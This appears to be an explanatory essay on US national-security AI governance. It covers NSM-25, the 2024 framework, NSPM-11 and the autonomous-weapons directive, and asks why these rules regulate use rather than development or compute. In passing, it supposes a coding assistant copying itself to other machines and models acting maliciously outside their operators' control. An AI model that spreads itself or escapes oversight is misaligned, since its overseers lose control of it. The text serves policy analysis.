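# Why US national-security AI rules govern use rather than development or compute

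## Use, development and compute as things a rule can govern

The United States regulates artificial intelligence (AI) in its armed forces and intelligence agencies largely through instructions that presidents and department heads give to their own officials. The main current text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. It replaced Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Both memoranda address the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other departments with a security role.

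Most duties in these rules begin when an agency uses an AI system for a particular purpose, and their strictness depends on that purpose. Such rules are called use-based. A development rule applies earlier, when someone trains or alters a model, whatever the model is for. A compute rule depends on how much computation goes into training, or on who controls the machines. The type of rule determines when an official first has to act. A model can exist for months before anyone uses it, and a use-based rule may require nothing during that time.

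### Training, weights and compute

Most of the recent concern is about large neural networks, the best known of which are language models. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). It makes each prediction through a long series of additions and multiplications that combine the text so far with billions of stored numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, whatever ability the model has in grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights.

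A model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training or getting the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models), while others keep the file secret and sell access to the model.

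Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a smaller, more selective set of data, and it produces a new set of weights. An agency can fine-tune a commercial or open model on its own reports so that the model handles the agency's jargon, formats and tasks. Fine-tuning can add skills, but it can also erode restraints that the original developer trained in, such as a refusal to help with weapons. A government-tuned model is a commercial or open model that an agency or its contractor has fine-tuned, often on classified data.

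The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. FLOP counts a total, like miles driven, while the similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, gives the speed of a machine. Researchers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, roughly two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

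6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Fine-tuning all the weights of the same model on one billion tokens of agency documents takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the compute used to train it originally. A rule that counts only the operations in a single run could therefore cover the company that made the original model but not the agency that adapted it, even when the adapted version is more dangerous.

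### Hardware, model, application, use

Rules can apply to AI at four points, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. Suppose the Pentagon obtains an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on classified intelligence reports and operational plans, and names the result Sextant.

Before Sextant exists, there are racks of specialised chips in a secure data centre. A rule at this point might require the owner to register the chips, or to report any training run above a set number of FLOP. The rule would apply before anyone knew what Sextant could do, and would apply equally to a weather model on the same machines.

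A training run produces a model, which is a file of weights. A rule could require engineers to test the model for general abilities, such as writing working malware, before anyone builds on it. A rule could also set how securely the Pentagon must store the file. Either rule would apply regardless of the model's planned purpose.

Programmers then build the model into an application. Sextant might be used in a search tool for analysts and also in a planning tool that sends tasks to drones. The application determines who can log in, which documents reach the model, and whether the output is text on a screen or a command to another machine. A rule at this stage could require a person to confirm each command, or the software to keep a log.

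Finally, a rule can govern use. Suppose one analyst has the search tool summarise a week of shipping reports, and a colleague has it draw up a list of people to track. Both tasks use the same chips, weights and software. A use-based rule might impose almost no duties for the summary, but could require tests, a written risk assessment and a senior official's approval for the tracking list.

Compute rules apply to the hardware or the training run it performs, and development rules apply to the model. Use-based rules apply to how a system is used, though in practice they also shape the application, since an agency has to build in the safeguards required for that use.

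Civilian agencies' AI rules already focus on use. Their main guidance, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), reserves its minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and states that precautions should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". In August 2026 the government's personnel office applied that test to hiring, advising that AI which helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that requires closer scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The advice does not depend on which model an agency buys or how much computation went into it.

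The definitions in the White House's NSPM-11 plainly cover the earlier points. They describe an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips and data centres through data and models up to applications, and they define AI security as protection across that whole stack, "from design through deployment". But a definition imposes no duty by itself, and finding out how many duties attach above the level of use requires reading the operative clauses one by one.

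### What counts as a national security system

Federal law divides government computing into national security systems and everything else, and different AI rules apply on each side. Congress drew the line in a section of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020). An information system that an agency or its contractor uses or operates falls on the security side if its "function, operation, or use" does any of the following:

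- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, leaving aside routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

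Under this definition, Sextant is part of a national security system when it runs inside the drone-planning tool, because the tool involves command and control. A related model fine-tuned on unclassified data and used for payroll would probably not qualify. While engineers are still training Sextant on a classified network, before it has any assigned use, the network qualifies because it holds classified information. The statute can therefore reach a model during development, but it does so because of the data, and the model's capabilities are not part of the test. A very capable model on an unclassified research cluster, with no mission yet, might not qualify.

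National security systems must meet information security requirements. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* requires the head of each agency to protect the information in such a system in proportion to the harm that could follow from its unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or destruction, and to follow standards that the president directs. The Committee on National Security Systems writes the common standards. According to ExecutiveGov, Trump re-established the committee by a separate memorandum a week after NSPM-11 and gave the director of the National Security Agency power to issue emergency directives in response to serious cyber threats. These requirements address theft, tampering and loss of access, which are old concerns in computing. They apply to a file of model weights much as they apply to a personnel database, and they predate worries about what a model might do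 if it escaped its operators' control.

The civilian AI rules in M-25-21, issued by the Executive Office of the President, exclude any AI that an agency is running as part of a national security system. NSM-25's requirements applied to the intelligence agencies and to nearly any other agency that used AI as part of such a system, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. For most agencies, therefore, which rules govern a model depends on what the agency is doing with it.

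### The force of each kind of document

A statute binds the president as well as the agencies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is weaker than a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) describes executive orders as instructions to executive officials on how to manage their agencies, which may affect private citizens by changing how officials carry out the law. Another of the service's reports, *Executive Orders*, explains that an order can have the force of law if the president issues it under a power he holds.

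The next president can revoke an executive order by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of notices telling contractors' employees that they need not join a union. The first President Bush required the notices, Clinton reversed him in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

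A presidential memorandum has the same substantive effect as an executive order, the Justice Department advised the White House in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), because legal effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than the form of the document. Both also stay in effect after a change of administration until a later president acts, unless the text provides otherwise. NSM-25, for example, outlasted the executive order that had called for it by more than sixteen months.

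NSPM-11 binds officials, but it includes the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Someone harmed when an agency ignores the memorandum would have to sue under another law. Enforcement depends on the chain of command and whatever oversight Congress and the inspectors general choose to exercise.

A Pentagon directive must give way to statutes and presidential orders. It sets policy inside one department, under the authority that Congress gives the secretary, and does not bind the CIA or the Department of Energy. The best-known example in this field is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which a legal alert on Mondaq calls the Pentagon's primary policy on such weapons. NSPM-11 ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days. Officials below the secretary also issue more detailed instructions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon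 CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes one that took effect in September 2026 and requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code.

How firm such a document is depends partly on who can grant exceptions. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including prohibitions on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The directive also covers AI in the department's national security systems. Pentagon directives do not necessarily contain such a clause, but a department can lift a ban that exists only in its own directive.

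### From Executive Order 14110 to NSPM-11

Five dates mark the main changes.

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that included reporting duties for companies training very large models. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on national security.
- **24 October 2024.** NSM-25 fulfilled that instruction. With it came a companion framework that listed prohibited and high-impact uses of AI and set minimum safeguards.
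- **20 January 2025.** Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. NSM-25 stayed in force.
- **3 April 2025.** The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf, issued M-25-21 in place of the Biden administration's civilian guidance.
- **5 June 2026.** NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that takes in the 2024 framework.

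Over the same years, the working assumption was that companies build the models and agencies use them. Biden observed in NSM-25 that the recent transformation of AI had happened "mostly outside of Government". On that assumption, it is reasonable enough for the state's rules for itself to begin at use, because others are responsible for the earlier stages. But the White House now allows national security agencies to customise AI, or develop it themselves, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and wants the results available for several missions where possible. In a case like Sextant, the engineers, training data and model weights would all be inside government before anyone had proposed a use. What follows when the state is the developer but its own rules begin at use?

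## How the 2024 framework and its 2026 replacement regulate use

The Biden White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a short document, alongside NSM-25. The framework contained the main government-wide rules for AI in national security systems from October 2024 to June 2026. Although no longer in force, it still deserves a close reading because nothing as specific has publicly replaced it and because NSM-25 directed each department to write its own guidance in line with it.

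### What the framework covered

The framework applied whenever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system. It covered AI that the government "developed, used, or procured", so an agency could not avoid the rules by building a tool instead of buying one. A footnote excluded several activities, including basic and applied research, trials of a product solely to decide whether to buy it, and the use of AI in controlled conditions to carry out the tests that the framework required. The research exclusion did not apply if the purpose was to develop a particular application within the agency.

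Because of the research exclusion, whether the framework applied to Sextant, the hypothetical model that the Pentagon fine-tunes on classified reports, could have depended on the purpose of the fine-tuning, even if the training run, data and resulting weights were identical. If engineers fine-tuned it to serve as a search tool for analysts, the framework applied because they had a particular application in view. If they fine-tuned it to find out how much classified data improves a general-purpose model, they could reasonably have argued that this was applied research and that the framework did not apply yet.

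### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The framework's first list contained nine prohibited uses. An agency could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, disability, religion or similar characteristics;
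- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting staff;
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning its readers;
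- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Several of these entries were narrower than they look. Two banned only unlawful conduct, which agencies had to avoid anyway. Others, such as the one on casualty estimates, allowed the use if an agency met a condition. The immigration and nuclear entries had no such exception. All nine covered things an agency might do with AI, regardless of the model's size or ability.

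A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. A use generally counted as high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to review every existing and planned use against this test. A lower threshold applied to seven listed kinds of activity, which the framework presumed to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These activities included tracking people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

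Two entries on this list come closest to covering the hazards of frontier AI. One begins "Designing, developing, testing, managing, or decommissioning" and applies to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that could be "at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable". The word "developing" refers to the materials, not to the AI. A laboratory would therefore have needed the safeguards if it used a model to plan work on a dangerous pathogen. If it only trained a model on data about the pathogen, this entry probably would not have applied until it used the model, even though the weights could help anyone who obtained them.

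The other entry covered "operating or deploying malicious software" that lets AI "automatically and without human oversight write or rewrite code". The code had to carry a risk of unintended operation, autonomous spread, or physical damage to, or disruption of, critical infrastructure. This was the closest the framework came to addressing loss of control, but it concerned programs designed to behave this way. A military cyber unit releasing such a program had to apply the safeguards, but an ordinary coding assistant that unexpectedly began copying itself to other machines would not have fitted the description. The general test for high impact might still have covered the assistant, but only if the officials reviewing its planned use had foreseen the danger.

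### What an agency had to do before a high-impact use

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI, whether new or already in service. The practices began with a risk and impact assessment. Officials had to identify the system's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks. The framework also advised them to document how the system might fail and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

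The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it for its intended purpose and planned deployment. Operators needed training in the system's limits and likely failures. The agency also had to check for discriminatory results, guard against excessive trust in the system, establish who was accountable for decisions, and keep monitoring the system in use.

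The 2024 framework also covered some aspects of training. As part of the risk assessment, agencies had to examine the quality of the data used to design and train the AI, or get a description from the supplier if they could not see the data. They were checking whether the data suited the intended purpose, so the duty still depended on a use. A separate instruction gave departments 270 days to set or update data management policies, including how to evaluate training data and what to do with models trained on information that later proved inaccurate, improperly obtained or too sensitive. This is a development rule by any ordinary reading, since it concerns what a model contains. However, the framework left the substance of the policies to each department and focused mostly on data quality, bias and privacy.

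A chief AI officer in each agency oversaw compliance and chaired a governance board of senior officials. The officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a specific application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. To do so, the officer had to consult officials such as the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers, and determine in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be told of the waiver within three days. Waivers applied only to the minimum practices, not to the prohibited uses, so they were narrower than the power that the Department of Homeland Security later gave its chief AI officer.

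Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each. Because the inventory counted uses, not models, it could omit a powerful model shared by forty offices if none of them used it for a high-impact task. The civilian inventory does not cover this gap, because the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI used within the intelligence agencies or as part of a national security system.

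### One model, four uses

Suppose the Pentagon had licensed a single language model in 2025 and four offices had used it. The duties would have differed as follows.

| Use | Status | What the office had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Running an unclassified payroll | Outside the framework; civilian rules applied | Follow the civilian safeguards only if the use met their threshold |
| Translating foreign broadcasts for an analyst | Inside the framework, probably not high-impact | Review the use against the definition; the minimum practices were optional |
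| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Prohibited unless the office met two conditions | Test rigorously, put trained and responsible staff in charge, and very probably follow every high-impact practice |
| Tracking a protester because of the protest | Prohibited | Refrain, with no waiver available |

At the start of 2025, the civilian guidance for payroll was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which reserved its minimum practices for uses affecting the public's rights and safety. M-25-21 replaced it that April. If the office had run its payroll on a classified network, perhaps to pay officers under cover, the framework would have applied instead. Using AI to calculate deductions would still have triggered very few requirements. Using it to recommend a recruit's starting salary would have triggered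 many more, because the framework's special category for decisions about staff included "determining pay or benefits packages" in the course of hiring. The office would have had to follow all the high-impact practices and, where appropriate, consult the workforce and obtain the recruit's consent. It would also have had to tell a recruit when AI had informed an adverse decision and, where practicable, let the recruit appeal to a human.

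A translation office could have moved into a stricter category without changing its software. Summarising foreign news is fairly harmless, but if the office used the same software to translate an intercepted telephone call, and the translation became a principal basis for detaining the caller, that use was high-impact. Someone in the office had to notice the change, because neither the model nor the network would have detected it.

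The rules fitted general-purpose models awkwardly. For example, the framework permitted casualty estimation only with rigorous testing and assurance within the system's "well-defined uses" and across its whole lifecycle. A program built to predict blast damage has well-defined uses, but a language model that can discuss blast damage, write poetry and debug code has them only if the agency restricts it to one of those tasks. The agency would have had to define the task narrowly and test the model on it, and the results would have shown little about the model's other capabilities.

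The ban used the word "solely", so it applied if the office tracked the protester only because she had exercised her right to protest. If the office also had evidence linking her to a planned attack, the ban no longer clearly applied, and classifying her as a suspected threat was a high-impact use that required safeguards. Which rule applied depended on the office's reasons, which are hard for an outside reviewer to establish.

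### Government tests of private frontier models

The framework was only half of Biden's policy. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also contained a long section on testing frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. That section covered what models could do, regardless of what their users intended.

The 2024 national-security memorandum on AI made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, the main point of contact for companies willing to submit models. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests covered whether a model could assist offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate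 the creation of other models with such abilities. A development rule might require similar tests, but companies could decline these.

Other agencies were to develop classified tests of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop rapid tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, and the Energy Department had the same period to seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Energy's first evaluations were to cover unmodified models and, as appropriate, models with fine-tuning or other changes "that could enhance performance". Officials therefore recognised in 2024 that fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous. The department was also to prepare, technically and legally, to move models into its test facilities, including models belonging to the government, but NSM-25 did not require any agency to submit a model.

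The White House specified that the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI for the government's own national security purposes. Under the framework, the agencies considering such use were responsible for those evaluations. A company's new model could therefore be tested for its general capabilities before release, while the Pentagon's fine-tuned version of the same model fell under rules that required testing for an intended purpose.

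NSM-25 had two provisions that covered development as well as use, but both were limited. The first required agencies that developed models substantially trained on biological or chemical data to follow the institute's safety guidance, where appropriate and feasible, but only if they made the models publicly available, so classified models were exempt. The second required heads of agencies to monitor, assess and mitigate risks directly tied to their "development and use of AI". The listed risks included physical harm, privacy, discrimination, poor performance, leaks of classified training data and manipulation by foreign states, but not a system acting outside its operators' control. The framework meant to implement this duty was organised by use.

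### What NSPM-11 put in place

The White House organised NSPM-11 around four pillars, each a general policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The memorandum has no list of prohibited uses or category of high-impact uses.

Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. Adaptation means modifying commercial or open-source AI for government missions, though agencies may develop their own in some cases. Under assurance, agencies must test their AI, make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and ensure that no supplier can switch it off or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It also forbids agencies to develop or use AI to censor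 free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

The prohibition in the last pillar covers development as well as use, unlike the corresponding list in the 2024 framework. An agency that trained a model to carry out unlawful surveillance would violate the policy even before using it. But the ban still depends on purpose, so it does not cover training a model with no particular purpose, however capable the result.

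When Trump rescinded NSM-25 and the framework, he ended the government-wide list of prohibited uses, the minimum practices, the waiver procedure, the inventory of high-impact uses, and NSM-25's instructions for voluntary testing of companies' models. Some of the guidance that individual departments wrote to implement the framework may have stayed in force, because the memorandum directs departments to revise their policies only after the new central guidance appears.

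Most of the substance was left for officials to write within 90 or 120 days.

| Due | Task | Lead officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI use in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB |
| 3 September | Classified annex | None named |
| 3 September | Roadmap for access to advanced computing | President's science adviser; OMB |
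| 3 October 2026 | Faster buying of advanced models from several vendors | Pentagon; intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Partnerships to help companies secure their AI | Pentagon; Energy Department; Director of National Intelligence; NSA |
| 3 October | Shared exchanges for data and models | The same four |
| 3 October | Reserve of AI experts from outside government | Office of Personnel Management |
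| 3 October | Training curriculum for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence; Pentagon |
| 3 October | Strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Pentagon; NSA |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Pentagon, through the NSA; Director of National Intelligence |

The governance policy is the designated successor to the 2024 framework, but no published version of it or of the revised weapons directive has been found. It is unclear whether officials completed the classified annex, the computing roadmap and the October tasks. The annex could exist without any announcement. White House officials review the risk-management strategy and the testing methods before publication, so the agencies may have met those deadlines without releasing anything.

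Departments have meanwhile continued to make their own rules. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted programming, in force since 8 September, requires human review and approval when AI changes code that affects security or safety, and developers remain fully accountable for code the AI writes. The instruction regulates use, but MeriTalk did not link it to NSPM-11.

The missing governance policy will probably be use-based too. Its assigned subject is "governance of AI use in national security systems", and the White House wants it to match the use-based civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as appropriate. The memorandum may affect companies sooner than officials. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts.

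### Did NSPM-11 remove the guardrails?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as relief from NSM-25, which it says burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Some readers outside government welcomed the new memorandum, including Rocco, who presents it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a useful modernisation of defence and intelligence institutions.

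The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected within days. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the old framework gave agencies concrete steps to follow, while NSPM-11 requires them to respect constitutional rights and privacy law but gives little guidance on how. EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the protections extend to noncitizens who count as U.S. persons. The wording cannot reduce anyone's constitutional rights, and another sentence in the same pillar refers to the Constitution without that limit, but an official writing detailed rules might well follow the narrower phrase.

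In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review of autonomous weapons, finds "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. The Biden and Trump administrations both held that humans must remain responsible for military AI, and he considers an update of the weapons directive sensible and already expected. However, he doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to implement a policy of responsible AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a larger change in testing. Biden's system relied on voluntary testing of frontier models by a civilian standards body, whereas Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term.

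EPIC and Horowitz are partly measuring different things. Before June 2026, an official could point to a specific ban on tracking a protester solely because she had protested. The current ban covers "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which leaves the hard question of what is lawful to the agency's lawyers. Presidential policy also no longer specifically requires trained staff to be responsible for the casualty estimate, but it keeps a general duty to test AI and hold commanders accountable. On the published text, EPIC has the stronger argument about safeguards. A new governance policy could restore most of them, but until it appears, nobody outside government can say how much of the loss is permanent.

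Horowitz's view is stronger as a description of the basic design. Neither memorandum based an agency's duties on how much computation went into a model, or required an agency to test its own models for dangerous general capabilities before choosing a use for them. Trump removed many of the duties attached to particular uses without replacing them with a general rule on development.

### Autonomous weapons as a hard case

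The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise, is the best counterexample to the claim that national security rules begin at use. It covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons as well as their use. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the first review, they check that the design allows commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, and that there are plans for realistic tests. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, so retraining the model inside an approved weapon could trigger one. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

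However, whether a system needs these reviews depends on the function it will perform. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If a human selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the same model found, identified and ranked them. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Suppose engineers put Sextant into an attack drone that chooses its own targets, and also into a program that breaks into enemy networks unaided. Only the drone needs approval from the senior officials, although the program may be more dangerous. Even for the drone, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review or an equivalent milestone, and training of the underlying model may have finished long before then.

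The revision was due by 3 September 2026, but none had publicly appeared by 2 December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had warned the Pentagon in June that a rewrite within 90 days might weaken testing and lead to friendly-fire incidents. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions to make them clearer rather than starting again. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on the next steps.

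Congress may settle part of the matter by statute. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive.

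## Why the rules were written around use

In the statement of policy that opens NSM-25, Biden explained why agencies should adopt AI and why they needed safeguards, but not why most of those safeguards should begin when an agency uses AI. Readers have to infer the reason from the wording of the memoranda, officials' remarks and outside commentary. Six explanations are plausible. They could all be partly true, though the drafters' own words support some better than others.

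### Division of labour with the civilian order

Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties on private developers and, in section 4.8, called for a separate memorandum on national security. NSM-25 could therefore leave developers largely to the order and focus on how agencies used AI. Biden's wording fits this account. He presented NSM-25 as fulfilling section 4.8 and described its voluntary tests of companies' models as consistent with the order's broader instructions on AI safety. He did not say that training by agencies was someone else's responsibility, so that part of the account is an inference.

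The order divided the work between companies and the state, but that division does not settle who should write the rules when the state itself trains a model. The drafters could foresee this, since NSM-25 gave the Energy Department 180 days to launch a pilot project on training, fine-tuning and running frontier-scale AI with data held at separate sites. It also told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities and, where appropriate, to build facilities that could handle frontier models. The division ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it cannot explain why he still included no general rule on development when he signed NSPM-11 more than sixteen months later.

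### The state as a buyer

Government agencies buy the leading models from the companies that build them. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, describes the United States as a major buyer of technology that others designed and that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Such a buyer can decide how to use the product and bargain over the contract, but has little say over a training run that finished before the sale. Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as an attempt to gain commercial leverage where the government lacks technical control. Under NSPM-11, the government offers companies large contracts and cooperation on security research, takes on several rival suppliers, and threatens to end the contracts of those that do not comply.

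Biden had already written in NSM-25 that much of the computing power and expertise behind modern AI was concentrated in the private sector. But neither he nor Nguyen says outright that this is why the rules apply only once AI is used, and Nguyen is mainly explaining the contract terms.

Buyers often set conditions on how suppliers make products, even products the buyers couldn't make themselves. The Pentagon does not build jet engines, but it can demand test records and send inspectors to the factory. It could also refuse to buy a model unless the developer provides evidence about the training data, the model's dangerous abilities and the security of the weights. The Pentagon's dependence on suppliers makes such terms harder to get, though less so now that several companies compete for its business. The argument that agencies are customers rather than developers also applies mainly to original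 training. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute, and an agency that fine-tunes a model is doing some of the development itself.

### Military responsibility for acts

Armed forces organise responsibility around orders and actions. The law of war, for instance, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules apply to a person's decision, and a commander who breaks them can be punished whatever the weapon. People trained in this tradition would naturally write AI rules based on who used a system, for what purpose, and on whose authority.

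A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI lawfully, and that the responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". Horowitz says experts in both parties have held that view for years.

The official also claimed that a human operator had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which sets approval rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The directive also weakens the explanation, because its reviews start before formal development. A military that cares about responsible commanders can therefore regulate development as well.

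Holding the operator responsible may also do little good if the fault arose earlier. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. That account does not show that an AI model caused the mistake. But an officer approving a strike may have no practical way to check information that someone else prepared months earlier, and training data can be even harder for the officer to inspect.

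### Civil liberties

In NSM-25, Biden linked the protection of rights to the government's use of AI. He wrote that the government must protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, and two sentences later that it "must develop safeguards for its use of AI tools". Surveillance and discrimination are things an agency does to a person, who can complain and may be able to sue. Model weights stored in a secure data centre have not yet injured anyone in a way that courts readily recognise.

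Advocates and legislators also tend to describe the danger in terms of use. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in its fight with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It is reasonable to infer that concerns like these shaped the 2024 list of prohibited uses, much of which deals with rights.

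However, civil liberties concerns do not explain why the rules still governed use after Trump removed most of the specific protections. If those concerns had been the main reason for regulating use, one might have expected the approach to change. Training can also harm privacy. A model fine-tuned on intercepted messages may later reproduce parts of them for a user who has no authority to read the originals, and a ban on particular uses would not remove those messages from the weights.

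### Fear of slowing American AI

Biden warned in NSM-25 that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not move with "responsible speed". He said competitors might soon devote resources to AI that American companies could not match without government support, and he made it policy to increase the supply of skilled workers and computing power. One explanation is that officials avoided development rules because compulsory tests, licences or limits on compute could slow the companies that gave the country its lead. The drafters clearly feared losing that lead, but they did not say in those passages that development rules threatened it.

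Rules on use can cause delays too. When the White House attacked NSM-25 in 2026, it complained that the memorandum had burdened adoption. Competition therefore explains why an administration might want fewer rules of every kind, but not why it would prefer rules on use to rules on development or compute.

Biden also thought some controls on development would help the country compete. He called testing infrastructure "essential" to preserving American leadership in AI and warned that foreign states would try to obtain the technical materials that make powerful AI cheaper to recreate or use. That risk gives officials who worry about China a good reason to want strict rules for guarding model weights.

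### Flexibility

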